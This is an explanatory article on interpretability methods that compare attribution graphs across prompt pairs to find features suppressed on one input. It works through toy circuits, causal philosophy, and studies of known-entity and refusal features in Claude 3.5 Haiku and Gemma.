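# Comparing attribution graphs across prompts to find features that fire on one input but not another

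## Attribution graphs and the features they leave out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent parts of the computation, and its edges show how much one part contributed to another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal workings. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced its current form in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

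An early example in the second paper is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph for that answer, a group of nodes for Dallas contributes to a group for Texas, which combines with nodes for "capital" to favour "Austin". Every node represents something that was active while the model ran. But some answers depend on something that stayed inactive, which the standard graph leaves out. The usual remedy is to build graphs for two related prompts, or just record what was active on each, and compare them.

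### Features and transcoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector in turn. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) use a large set of neurons to process the information at each position.

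Neurons make poor units for an explanation, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, a sparse dictionary, that re-expresses the model's internal values in more readable units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making attribution graphs, give the general form, which comes down to two equations:

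z = f(E·h + b)

h′ ≈ D·z + c

Here h is a vector from somewhere inside the model. The matrix E has one row per feature, which scores how strongly h points in that feature's direction. The function f sets low scores to zero, and the resulting vector z contains the features' activations. The matrix D has one column per feature, and the sum of these columns, weighted by the activations, approximates the target vector h′ (b and c are constants). Training favours a close approximation and few non-zero entries in z. The dictionary usually has far more features than h has dimensions, often 32 times as many or more, so that each feature can specialise. A feature is therefore a learned direction that is active on few inputs. To label one, researchers read the texts on which it is most active, which often share an obvious theme.

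The dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which describes a state of the model, when h and h′ are the same vector. It is a transcoder, which stands in for part of the model's computation, when h is the input to an MLP and h′ is its output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs considerably. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a dictionary with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features that did little but pass the signal along. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at the first layer.

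In these CLTs, the function f is a JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold. A score below the threshold gives an activation of exactly zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. A feature that just missed its threshold therefore has the same activation as one that was nowhere near it. Most features are inactive on any given token. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, or fewer than one in 100,000.

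### From a dictionary to a graph

Swapping every MLP in a model for its CLT reconstruction produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, their best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. Small reconstruction errors at one layer feed into the next and grow.

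A local replacement model matches the original model exactly, but only on one prompt. To build it, researchers run the original model on that prompt, measure the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. Attention patterns are the weights that set how much each position draws from each earlier position, and normalisation denominators are the numbers the model divides its vectors by to control their scale. The only nonlinear step left is then the features' own thresholds.

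The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's outputs on that prompt. It is not guaranteed to do so on any other prompt because its error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains of the same construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Freezing attention also limits the graph, which accounts for the information that moved between positions but not for why the attention layers moved it.

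The graph has four types of node. Token embeddings, the model's initial vectors for the words in the prompt, are the starting points. Feature nodes represent active features, each at a particular token position. Error nodes represent the gaps that the researchers added back. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for them. Output nodes represent the candidate next tokens. The full graph may have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the most influential part before reading it.

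An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source feature's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight from source to target. The weight adds up all the linear routes by which the source's output can reach the target's input, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention layers. Because everything between the two is linear, the edges into a feature sum to its score before the threshold:

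h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + …

This is what makes the graphs attractive. The edges divide a feature's score exactly among its sources, positive and negative, with nothing left over.

If a source feature did not fire, its activation a(s) is zero, so A(s→t) is zero for every target, however large the weight. With no nonzero outgoing edges, the feature gets no node in the graph. This is accurate, since the feature added nothing to any sum, but it makes the graph less useful for explaining why the model gave this answer and not another. Part of the reason may be that a feature that would have strongly favored another answer was inactive.

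The edges *into* the silent feature still matter. Its score h(t) fell short of the threshold, but that score is still a sum of contributions, some of which may be strongly negative. The feature responsible for the silence can therefore appear in the graph as an ordinary active node while its most important edge is missing, because the graph has no node for the silent feature.

### Disinhibition

One thing can make an outcome possible by stopping whatever would have blocked it. This is called disinhibition in neuroscience and double prevention in philosophy. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, discusses the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's example of firing a gun. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge, which fires the gun. The trigger supplies none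 of the force, so a list of everything that pushed on the bullet would include the spring and the powder but not the finger on the trigger.

Brains have circuits of the same shape. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication* describes one in the cerebral cortex. VIP interneurons, named for a peptide they produce, strongly inhibit SST interneurons, which inhibit pyramidal cells. Exciting the VIP cells therefore reduces the inhibition of the pyramidal cells, although the VIP cells don't excite them through this circuit. The cingulate cortex uses the circuit to strengthen visual neurons' responses to the line orientations they prefer without changing their responses to others. Someone who recorded only the cells that were firing would find active VIP and pyramidal cells but have no obvious way to connect them.

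Philosophers disagree about whether double prevention is causation. Skow says it depends on whether the blocker had already started blocking. On his view, pulling a gun's trigger is a cause of the shot because it interrupts the sear, which was already holding the spring back. But if an enemy fighter breaks down before it can intercept a bomber, the breakdown is not a cause of the bombing, because the fighter never blocked anything. Disinhibition in a language model looks more like the fighter case. The model computes each feature's activation once at each position, so a suppressed feature never starts to fire and there is no blocking to interrupt. On Skow's view, the suppressing feature would therefore not be a cause of the answer. The distinction matters little for interpretability, because in both kinds of case the outcome would have been different without the first event, and researchers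 want to find that dependence.

### Finding a feature that did not fire

Ameisen and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that only active features take part in the mechanism behind a response. Because few features are active at once, this assumption lets them study a few hundred features instead of tens of millions. They know it is false in at least one case, in which features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph by hand, as a target, and see which edges kept its score down. But this gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no prior suspicion, and a researcher without one is unlikely to guess the right feature among 30 million.

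Their main remedy is to compare two prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an invented name, and consider only features active on at least one of them. The candidates are the features that fire on one prompt but not the other, since firing on one shows that they could have fired on an input similar to the other. This leaves far fewer features to examine. At 235 active features per token, two ten-token prompts have at most about 4,700 active feature nodes between them, and many of those will be common to both. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be "key to many circuit analyses going forward".

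Comparing graphs across prompts still requires a hypothesis. The researcher no longer has to guess which feature matters, but does have to guess which second prompt will make it fire. The choice is fairly obvious with familiar and invented names, but not when nobody has any idea what the model might have done instead.

That is presumably why Ameisen and colleagues also float a method that needs no second prompt, though they did not test it. They suggest ablating active features, that is, setting their activations to zero, and collecting the silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. For direct effects the edge formula gives the condition. If θ(t) is the threshold of a silent feature t, then removing the source s switches t on when

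h(t) − A(s→t) > θ(t)

Since h(t) started below the threshold, this can happen only if A(s→t) is negative, meaning that s was suppressing t.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long the resulting list would be. Li took pairs of sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Across five public pairs, zeroing one active feature at the earlier layer changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Some turnover is close to automatic, because these autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. When one drops out, the next-highest usually replaces it. A CLT has a separate threshold for each feature instead, and might well show less turnover. Still, the figures suggest that features are commonly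 one ablation away from firing, and that a search of this kind would return many unimportant ones.

Another of Li's results also indicates that predicting that a silent feature would have fired is not enough to show that its silence mattered. An attribution graph predicts the effect of an ablation while keeping the original set of active features. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of silent features, and then selects the active set again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. It is therefore possible to predict fairly well which silent features will become active at the next layer. Yet when Li wrote the improved activations back into the model, they predicted its output on a test of subject–verb agreement *less*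 accurately than the standard graph's did. The features that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the model had actually undergone.

The proposal could also miss a feature when either of two others is enough to keep it inactive, because removing only one of them changes nothing. Such redundancy is probably common, since Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in a single graph. They also report that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the model's output, so they have to push activations to negative values.

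A different escape would be to forget about individual prompts and study the dictionary's weights directly. The part of w(s→t) that runs straight along the residual stream is the same on every prompt, and it exists whether or not either feature fires, so inhibition ought to show up as a large negative number. Unfortunately, so does a lot of noise. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every pair has some weight between them, and pairs that never fire together can have large weights that never affect anything. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. The filter they settled on, which they call target-weighted expected residual attribution, multiplies each weight V(s→t) by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text:

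filtered weight = V(s→t) × (average of a(s) × a(t)) ÷ (average of a(t))

If feature s perfectly inhibits feature t, the two never fire on the same token. The product a(s) × a(t) is then zero on every token, so its average is zero and the filter removes the connection. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the more certain the filter is to remove the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. They found a notable difference in large negative weights between the full set of connections and those whose two features ever fired together. They note that a strong negative weight might itself prevent the two features from firing together. They still need a filter, because a significant share of even the largest positive weights also joined features that never fired together.

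Their other method of reducing interference does better on this point. For a study of arithmetic, they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. An inhibitor and its target can both meet that threshold without ever being active on the same problem. This extends the prompt-pair comparison to 10,000 inputs. Both methods work because a feature that is silent on one input can be included if it is active on another.

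The main alternative to comparing attribution graphs is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another prompt, and observes how the output changes. Patching doesn't require a dictionary or a list of active features, but, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, it generally doesn't produce linear edge weights that show how one unit affects the next.

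## What a difference between two graphs proves, worked through with numbers

Ameisen and colleagues describe their comparison of familiar and invented names, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", in only a few sentences, so anyone repeating it has to make several more choices.

### From two prompts to a list of features

The tokens in the two prompts have to line up, because each node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular position. Suppose "Jordan" is one token but "Batkin" is two. Everything after the name then comes one position later in the second prompt, and a feature that behaved identically on both would look like two differences. Choosing names with the same number of tokens avoids the problem. If that isn't possible, the researcher can match positions by role, for example by comparing the last tokens of the two names.

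Both graphs also have to be computed for the same target. If each were computed for the model's answer to its own prompt, the first target might be the word "basketball" and the second the opening word of an apology. The edges would then measure contributions to different quantities, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. So the researcher picks one target, such as the score for "basketball" or the activation of a "can't answer" feature, and computes the edges into it on both prompts.

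The next step is to record every feature's activation on both prompts before pruning either graph. Pruning removes nodes with little estimated influence on the output along the paths in the graph. A feature that mattered only because it silenced another feature may have no such path, so pruning would delete the suppressor the researcher is looking for.

Comparing the two records gives a list of features that were active on only one prompt. Being on the list is weak evidence that a feature is important. If a feature has a threshold of 1, its activation jumps from 0 to 1.05 when its score rises from 0.95 to 1.05, so a trivial change in its input can put it on the list. The researcher still has to estimate how much each listed feature affects the target.

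*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a test with closely controlled prompts. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, had 12 paragraphs that each gave a different instruction. The researchers wrote eight user queries, each designed to draw on one of the paragraphs, and built a graph for each query. The baseline graph used the same system prompt followed by a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader. For every query and all three architectures they tried, the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution was higher than in the baseline.

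The 12 paragraphs were the same each time, so they were easy to line up. But the model's reply changed with the query, so each comparison was between graphs of different outputs. A paragraph's share can also rise because the other paragraphs contributed less. The test is good evidence that a comparison can identify the right paragraph, but it doesn't show how much that paragraph's own contribution grew.

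### Changed activations and changed weights

An edge is an activation times a weight, so it can differ between two prompts if either number changes. The weight can change because normalisation denominators differ between prompts, and because the part of the weight that runs through the attention layers scales with each prompt's attention patterns.

Let a(A) and w(A) be the activation and weight on prompt A, and a(B) and w(B) the same quantities on prompt B. The difference between the two edges is

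a(A)w(A) − a(B)w(B)

Subtracting and adding a(A)w(B) leaves the total unchanged and allows the terms to be regrouped:

a(A)w(A) − a(B)w(B) = [a(A) − a(B)]w(B) + a(A)[w(A) − w(B)]

The first term on the right is the effect of the changed activation, calculated with prompt B's weight. The second term is the effect of the changed attention and normalisation.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on prompt A, which gives an edge of 2.0. On prompt B the feature is inactive, so it has no edge. Suppose also that the feature reaches the target only through one attention head, which gives the feature's position half of its attention on prompt A and a tenth on prompt B. The weight on prompt B is then 0.1, so restoring the feature's activation to 4 there would add only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 of the 2.0 difference. The other 1.6 comes from the change in attention. Prompt B's graph doesn't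 show the 0.1 weight, because an inactive feature has no node, so the researcher has to calculate it separately.

The regrouping could also have gone the other way:

a(A)w(A) − a(B)w(B) = [a(A) − a(B)]w(A) + a(B)[w(A) − w(B)]

With the same numbers, this version assigns the full 2.0 to the changed activation and nothing to the changed weight. Both versions are correct, but they assign the 1.6 differently because that part exists only when the activation and the weight change together. The choice between them depends on which run the researcher wants to alter. Removing the feature from prompt A would lower the target by 2.0, while adding it to prompt B would raise the target by 0.4. There is no single answer to how much of the difference is due to the feature until the researcher specifies one of these changes.

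The differences over all sources, including features active on both prompts, add up to the total change in the target's score. A feature with a weight of 0.5 on both prompts and an activation of 6 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B accounts for 2.0 of the change, as much as the feature in the last example. A list of features active on only one prompt would leave it out.

A difference between two graphs leaves out anything that is the same on both prompts, even if the answer depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65 per cent confidence. In the graph, features for Michael Jordan lead to features about basketball, while the words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote naming any sport. Ablating either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the score for "basketball".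 A matching prompt with an invented name would still contain "plays the sport of", so the sport features would probably be active on both prompts and the comparison would leave them out.

Researchers often want to leave out the features that two graphs share. Ameisen and colleagues suggest excluding features that are present across a whole family of prompts, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem, because they are necessary but boring. The remaining features explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, but they don't completely explain either answer.

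### A circuit with one suppressor and one bystander

A simplified version of the circuit for familiar names shows what a comparison can and can't establish. Let C be a "can't answer" feature, which pushes the model toward saying that it doesn't know. C receives 4 from features that recognise the format of a dialogue with an assistant. It also receives −2 times the activation of K, a "known name" feature. C fires if its total score is above 1:

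score of C = 4 − 2K

With a known name, K is 3 and C's score is 4 − 6 = −2, so C doesn't fire and the model answers. With an invented name, K is 0 and C's score is 4, so C fires through disinhibition and the model declines.

We can add a feature, S, that responds to celebrities but has no weight on C. Its activation is 2 with the known name and 0 with the invented one. The comparison now lists K and S as active only with the known name, and C as active only with the invented one. The list correctly includes C, the inactive feature that mattered but was missing from the known-name graph. But it doesn't show whether K or S suppressed C.

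Intervening on each feature separates them:

| Run | K | S | C's score | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 3 | 2 | −2 | silent |
| Known name, K removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | active |
| Known name, S removed | 3 | 0 | −2 | silent |
| Invented name | 0 | 0 | 4 | active |
| Invented name, K added | 3 | 0 | −2 | silent |
| Invented name, S added | 0 | 2 | 4 | active |

Once the comparison has found C, a quicker way to get a provisional answer is to add C to the known-name graph as a target and read the edges into it, which are 4 from the dialogue features, −6 from K and 0 from S. These values strongly suggest that K is what suppresses C. But the zero edge only means that S has no influence through the paths the graph includes. S might still affect C indirectly by changing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues hold those patterns fixed in their interventions as well as in their graphs,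 so an experiment of that type wouldn't detect this influence either. To rule S out, the researcher has to remove it and let the model recompute its attention.

The toy circuit also shows how a strict list can mislead. Suppose the invented name sounds slightly familiar, so that K is 1 on the second prompt instead of 0. C's score is then 4 − 2 = 2, and C still fires. But K is now active on both prompts, so the list of features active only with the known name contains just S, the bystander. A list of features whose activations changed by a large amount, and not just those that switched on or off, would still include K.

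The dialogue features are not on the list because they contribute 4 on both prompts. But without them, C's score with the invented name would be 0, and C would not fire.

### The method of difference

Comparing a pair of prompts relies on what the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called the method of difference. If something happens in one case but not in another, and the sole difference in circumstances is a factor present only in the first, then that factor is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mill argued that two cases are enough for a rigorous conclusion, and that the conclusion holds even if the same thing has other causes on other occasions. If K silenced C on the Jordan prompt, for example, that remains true even if something else silences C on a prompt about the capital of France.

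The argument only works if the two cases differ in one relevant respect. Michael Jordan differs from Michael Batkin in several, since he is famous, is an athlete, and has a surname that is also the name of a country. If the model answers a question about Jordan and declines one about Batkin, the method shows that something about the name made the difference, but not that fame did.

Even in a perfect pair of prompts, changing one name changes the activations of many features at once. Comparing the two runs establishes that the change to the prompt caused the change in the answer, but it can't single out any one of those features as the cause. To draw a causal conclusion about K, the researcher needs two runs that are identical up to the point where K is active in one and not in the other, which an ablation provides. Only the ablation supports a causal claim about the feature, because it applies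 Mill's method to the feature, while a graph comparison applies it to the prompt.

More prompt pairs can shorten the list if they vary in useful ways. Suppose another bystander responds to athletes. Fifty more pairs of famous athletes and invented names would leave it on the list, but one pair with a famous novelist in place of the athlete would remove it. Mill complained that people rely too much on the number of cases, when a single case that eliminates a candidate is worth more than any number that eliminate nothing. He called the combined approach the joint method of agreement and difference, which identifies a factor that is present whenever the effect occurs and absent whenever it doesn't. He ranked it just below the direct method of difference.

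However, the joint method can't remove S if S responds to every famous name that K responds to. K and S then have the same cause, and no set of ordinary prompts will separate them.

Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened without them have met this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this type, dealt with two effects of a common cause. His comparison keeps the past as it was and changes only the event in question. If S had been silent in the toy circuit, the name would still have been "Michael Jordan", K would still have been 3, and C would still have been silent. Ablating S makes this comparison on the actual model. Lewis ruled out inferring a different past from the changed event, which he called backtracking. Here, that would mean assuming that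 if S had been silent, the name must have been unfamiliar. K would then have been silent too and C would have fired, which would wrongly make S a cause of C's silence.

### When two features do the same job

Ablation gives a clear answer in the toy circuit because K is the only suppressor. Add a second one, L, with the same activation and the same weight as K:

score of C = 4 − 2K − 2L

With the known name, K and L are both 3 and C's score is 4 − 6 − 6 = −8. Removing either K or L alone raises the score to −2, and C still doesn't fire. Removing both raises it to 4, and C fires. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would therefore conclude that neither K nor L keeps C from firing, although together they are the only reason it doesn't.

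This is overdetermination, which in standard usage refers to causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). In one of the paper's examples, Bob dies of poison that both Jane and Julie gave him. If either dose alone would have killed him, he would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on neural networks systematically miss redundant causes like these. An MLP layer's output has many neurons acting at once, and some of them probably have similar effects on what comes next. The paper also points out that engineers can remove parts of a trained model, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance. This general evidence of redundancy doesn't show that any particular suppressor has a duplicate,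 but it makes a negative result from a single ablation hard to trust. Ameisen and colleagues also consider necessity too restrictive a test, because they often observe several mechanisms contributing to a computation in parallel.

The comparison works better here because it lists both K and L, which are active with the known name and silent with the invented one, whether or not either was necessary. The list still contains S, and it still doesn't show which features are suppressors. The edges into C, which are 4, −6 and −6, do show this, at least provisionally. Since 4 − 6 is below C's threshold of 1, either suppressor would have been enough on its own.

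Mill observed that when causes combine as forces do in mechanics, their separate effects merge into one total, and experiments mostly can't recover them. He thought the only adequate approach was to calculate the total from the known laws of each cause. An attribution graph allows roughly that calculation because it breaks the total into its parts, but the result is only as accurate as the graph.

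Another way to find the two suppressors is to add each candidate feature to the invented-name run, one at a time. Adding K alone gives C a score of −2, which turns it off, and adding L alone does the same. Adding S does nothing. If the comparison produces 20 candidates, this takes 20 experiments, whereas ablating every pair in the known-name run would take 190.

But adding features one at a time fails in the opposite case, where both suppressors are too weak to silence C alone. Suppose K and L each contribute −2 instead of −6:

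| Run | C's score if each suppressor contributes −6 | C's score if each contributes −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known name | −8, silent | 0, silent |
| Known name, one removed | −2, silent | 2, active |
| Known name, both removed | 4, active | 4, active |
| Invented name, one added | −2, silent | 2, active |
| Invented name, both added | −8, silent | 0, silent |

Removing one feature from the known-name run reveals the weak suppressors, and adding one to the invented-name run reveals the strong ones, but each test misses the other kind. Running both would catch both kinds, as long as the weights are similar on the two prompts. If a change in attention cut K's weight on C from −2 to −0.4 with the invented name, adding K there would leave C at 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. C would keep firing, so the test would miss K even though K strongly suppresses C on the known-name prompt.

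A backup suppressor is even harder to find. Suppose K also inhibits L, so that L fires only if K doesn't. Let L receive 3 from the known name and −2 times K, with a threshold of 1. With the known name, L's score is 3 − 6 = −3, so L doesn't fire, and K alone keeps C from firing. If the researcher removes K, L's score rises to 3, L fires, and C's score is again 4 − 6 = −2. Ablating K therefore doesn't change the model's behavior, just as it wouldn't if K had no effect on C.

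This time the comparison lists K and C but misses L. K inhibits L when the name is known, and nothing activates L when the name is invented, so L is inactive on both prompts and no comparison of the two will find it. To find L, the researcher would have to ablate K and record the activations again.

Philosophers call this preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds back when he sees the first pull her trigger. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin hadn't fired, but she still killed him. Lewis's solution was to trace a chain of dependence through the bullet. The bullet depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet because the second assassin has already held back by the time it's in the air.

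K keeps C silent by contributing −6 to its score. If the researcher cancels that contribution while keeping L silent, C's score rises to 4 and it fires. Ameisen and colleagues' constrained patching can do this. It changes a feature's output over a range of layers but doesn't let the MLPs within that range respond to the change. If L is inside the range and C comes after it, L stays silent and C fires, which correctly identifies K as the feature that was suppressing C. If L comes after the range but before C, L fires in K's place and C stays silent. Ablating K can therefore give opposite results depending on where the researcher ends the range.

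## Case studies in which a comparison pointed to a missing feature

The suppressor and the "can't answer" feature of the toy circuit have real counterparts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found them by asking the model to say in one word which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then the same for Michael Batkin. The model answers "Basketball" for Jordan, but for Batkin it apologises and explains that it can't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

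### A default that familiar names switch off

They started with the Batkin graph, using the first word of the apology as the target. Features for sports activated features that promote naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features more strongly promoted an apology, and the model apologised. The "can't answer" features received input directly from features that fire broadly on prompts laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. They also received input from "unknown name" features, which were driven by the words of the name and by a feature for first names in general. So the model seems to decline by default, and to treat a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

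If declining is the default, something has to switch it off when the model knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that features for familiar people and answerable questions do this. To check, they built a graph for the Jordan prompt with the "can't answer" features as the target. Each of those features was inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. In the graph, features for Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which had negative edges into the "can't answer" features.

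A strict list of features active on only one prompt would therefore have missed some of them. Lindsey and colleagues instead saw the features in the Batkin graph, guessed what would silence them, and used the Jordan prompt to test the guess. This approach is more directed than searching through every difference between two graphs.

They then used the same features to explain a wrong answer. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined to name one. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't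 answer" features.

The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | The model sometimes gave a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | The model still didn't decline |
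| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | The model made up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model declined once the inhibition was strong enough |

In the first pair of prompts, Jordan's name is familiar and the model can name his sport, while Batkin's name is unfamiliar and the model has no sport to give. The Karpathy question separates familiarity with the name from having the answer. Karpathy's name is familiar, but the model didn't have a correct answer ready, and several "known answer" features still fired. At least some of these features seem to respond to familiarity with the person, so the label "known answer" is generous. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that the model wrongly guessed it could name a paper because it recognised the name. They leave open whether the mechanism involves any deeper self-knowledge.

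The Jordan results are the least clear-cut. Inhibiting the "known answer" features should have let the default return, but it produced an occasional odd word instead of an apology. Other suppressors might have kept the "can't answer" features partly silent, or the features that start an apology might need more than the removal of their inhibitors to activate. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions that were large compared with the features' normal activations, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

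### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had reported features of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and Lindsey and colleagues present their own results as corroboration. The agreement is good evidence that the features are real, since the two teams used different models and different kinds of dictionary. However, because the features were already known, the Jordan comparison is a poor test of whether the method can find a feature nobody suspected.

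Ferrando and colleagues compared feature activations, rather than graphs, across a large set of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They first asked the model for facts about each one. If it got at least two right, they counted the entity as known, and if it got all of them wrong, they counted it as unknown. They discarded the rest. The division depends on what the model could recall, not on how famous the entity is, although they acknowledge that the model may sometimes have guessed correctly or have known other facts they didn't ask for.

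For each feature in a set of public sparse autoencoders, they then recorded whether it was active at the last token of the entity's name, and calculated a separation score:

known score = share of known entities on which the feature fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

A feature that fires on every known entity and no unknown ones scores 1, and a feature that fires equally often on both scores 0. The unknown score reverses the subtraction. Ferrando and colleagues calculated the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score of the four. A feature that scores 0.5 on all four therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs. This rule filters out features that respond only to athletes, for example. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2 per cent of tokens in random text,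 because those were unlikely to be specific to names.

The best features came from the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the top known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected if the features track what the model has learned.

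A feature could have a high separation score without affecting the model's answers, so Ferrando and colleagues intervened on a version of the model further trained as a chat assistant while it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, the model declined to answer some of them. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of them, while adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced the number it declined. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector at the layers where they were added.

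They also ran the opposite experiment, editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model then declined far fewer questions, which shows that the unmodified model was relying on that direction, or on something that overlaps with it, to decline. This is more convincing than adding a very large vector, which shows that the model can respond to a direction, but perhaps only when forced to. The dictionaries came from the base version of the model, which had learned only to continue text, so later training seems to have put an existing direction to a new use. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

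The two studies differ in which kind of feature had more effect on whether the model answered. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature could make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while the known-entity feature had a small effect on refusals overall. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, but activating the "known answer" features made it answer the Batkin question. The models, dictionaries and intervention methods all differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Comparing prompts can identify the same two kinds of feature in two models, but it doesn't show how much each model depends on them.

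Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect that a standard attribution graph could not have shown, because it freezes attention. In Gemma, certain attention heads move facts about an entity from the last token of its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to that token when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature at that token reduced their attention to it, even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature therefore seems to work partly by preventing later layers from retrieving the facts.

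In a last comparison, Ferrando and colleagues took questions that the model did answer and compared feature activations on the tokens just before right and wrong answers. They ranked features by the difference in average activation relative to how much the activations varied, so a feature could be active in both groups and still qualify. The best one in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, also fires on text about unknown or undisclosed information. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activation would identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the model had some internal trace of uncertainty on questions it went on to get wrong, but the feature did not cleanly separate the two groups.

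### Features that hold back a "Yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) kept the words of the prompt the same and changed the model's internal state, which avoided the many differences that changing a name introduces. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. On some runs they added a vector for a concept such as bread to the residual stream, a little over halfway through the model's 62 layers. The model sometimes reported an injected thought on these runs, and never reported one on runs without an injection.

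Every token lines up between runs with and without an injection, but the injection, like a changed name, still affects many features at once. The researchers used a transcoder dictionary and ranked features by how strongly each one pushed the final output toward "No" and away from "Yes", then took the top 200 as candidates. Many of these "gate" features were most active with no injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger, whether the researchers added the concept vector or subtracted it. This resembles the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which other features have to suppress a default response.

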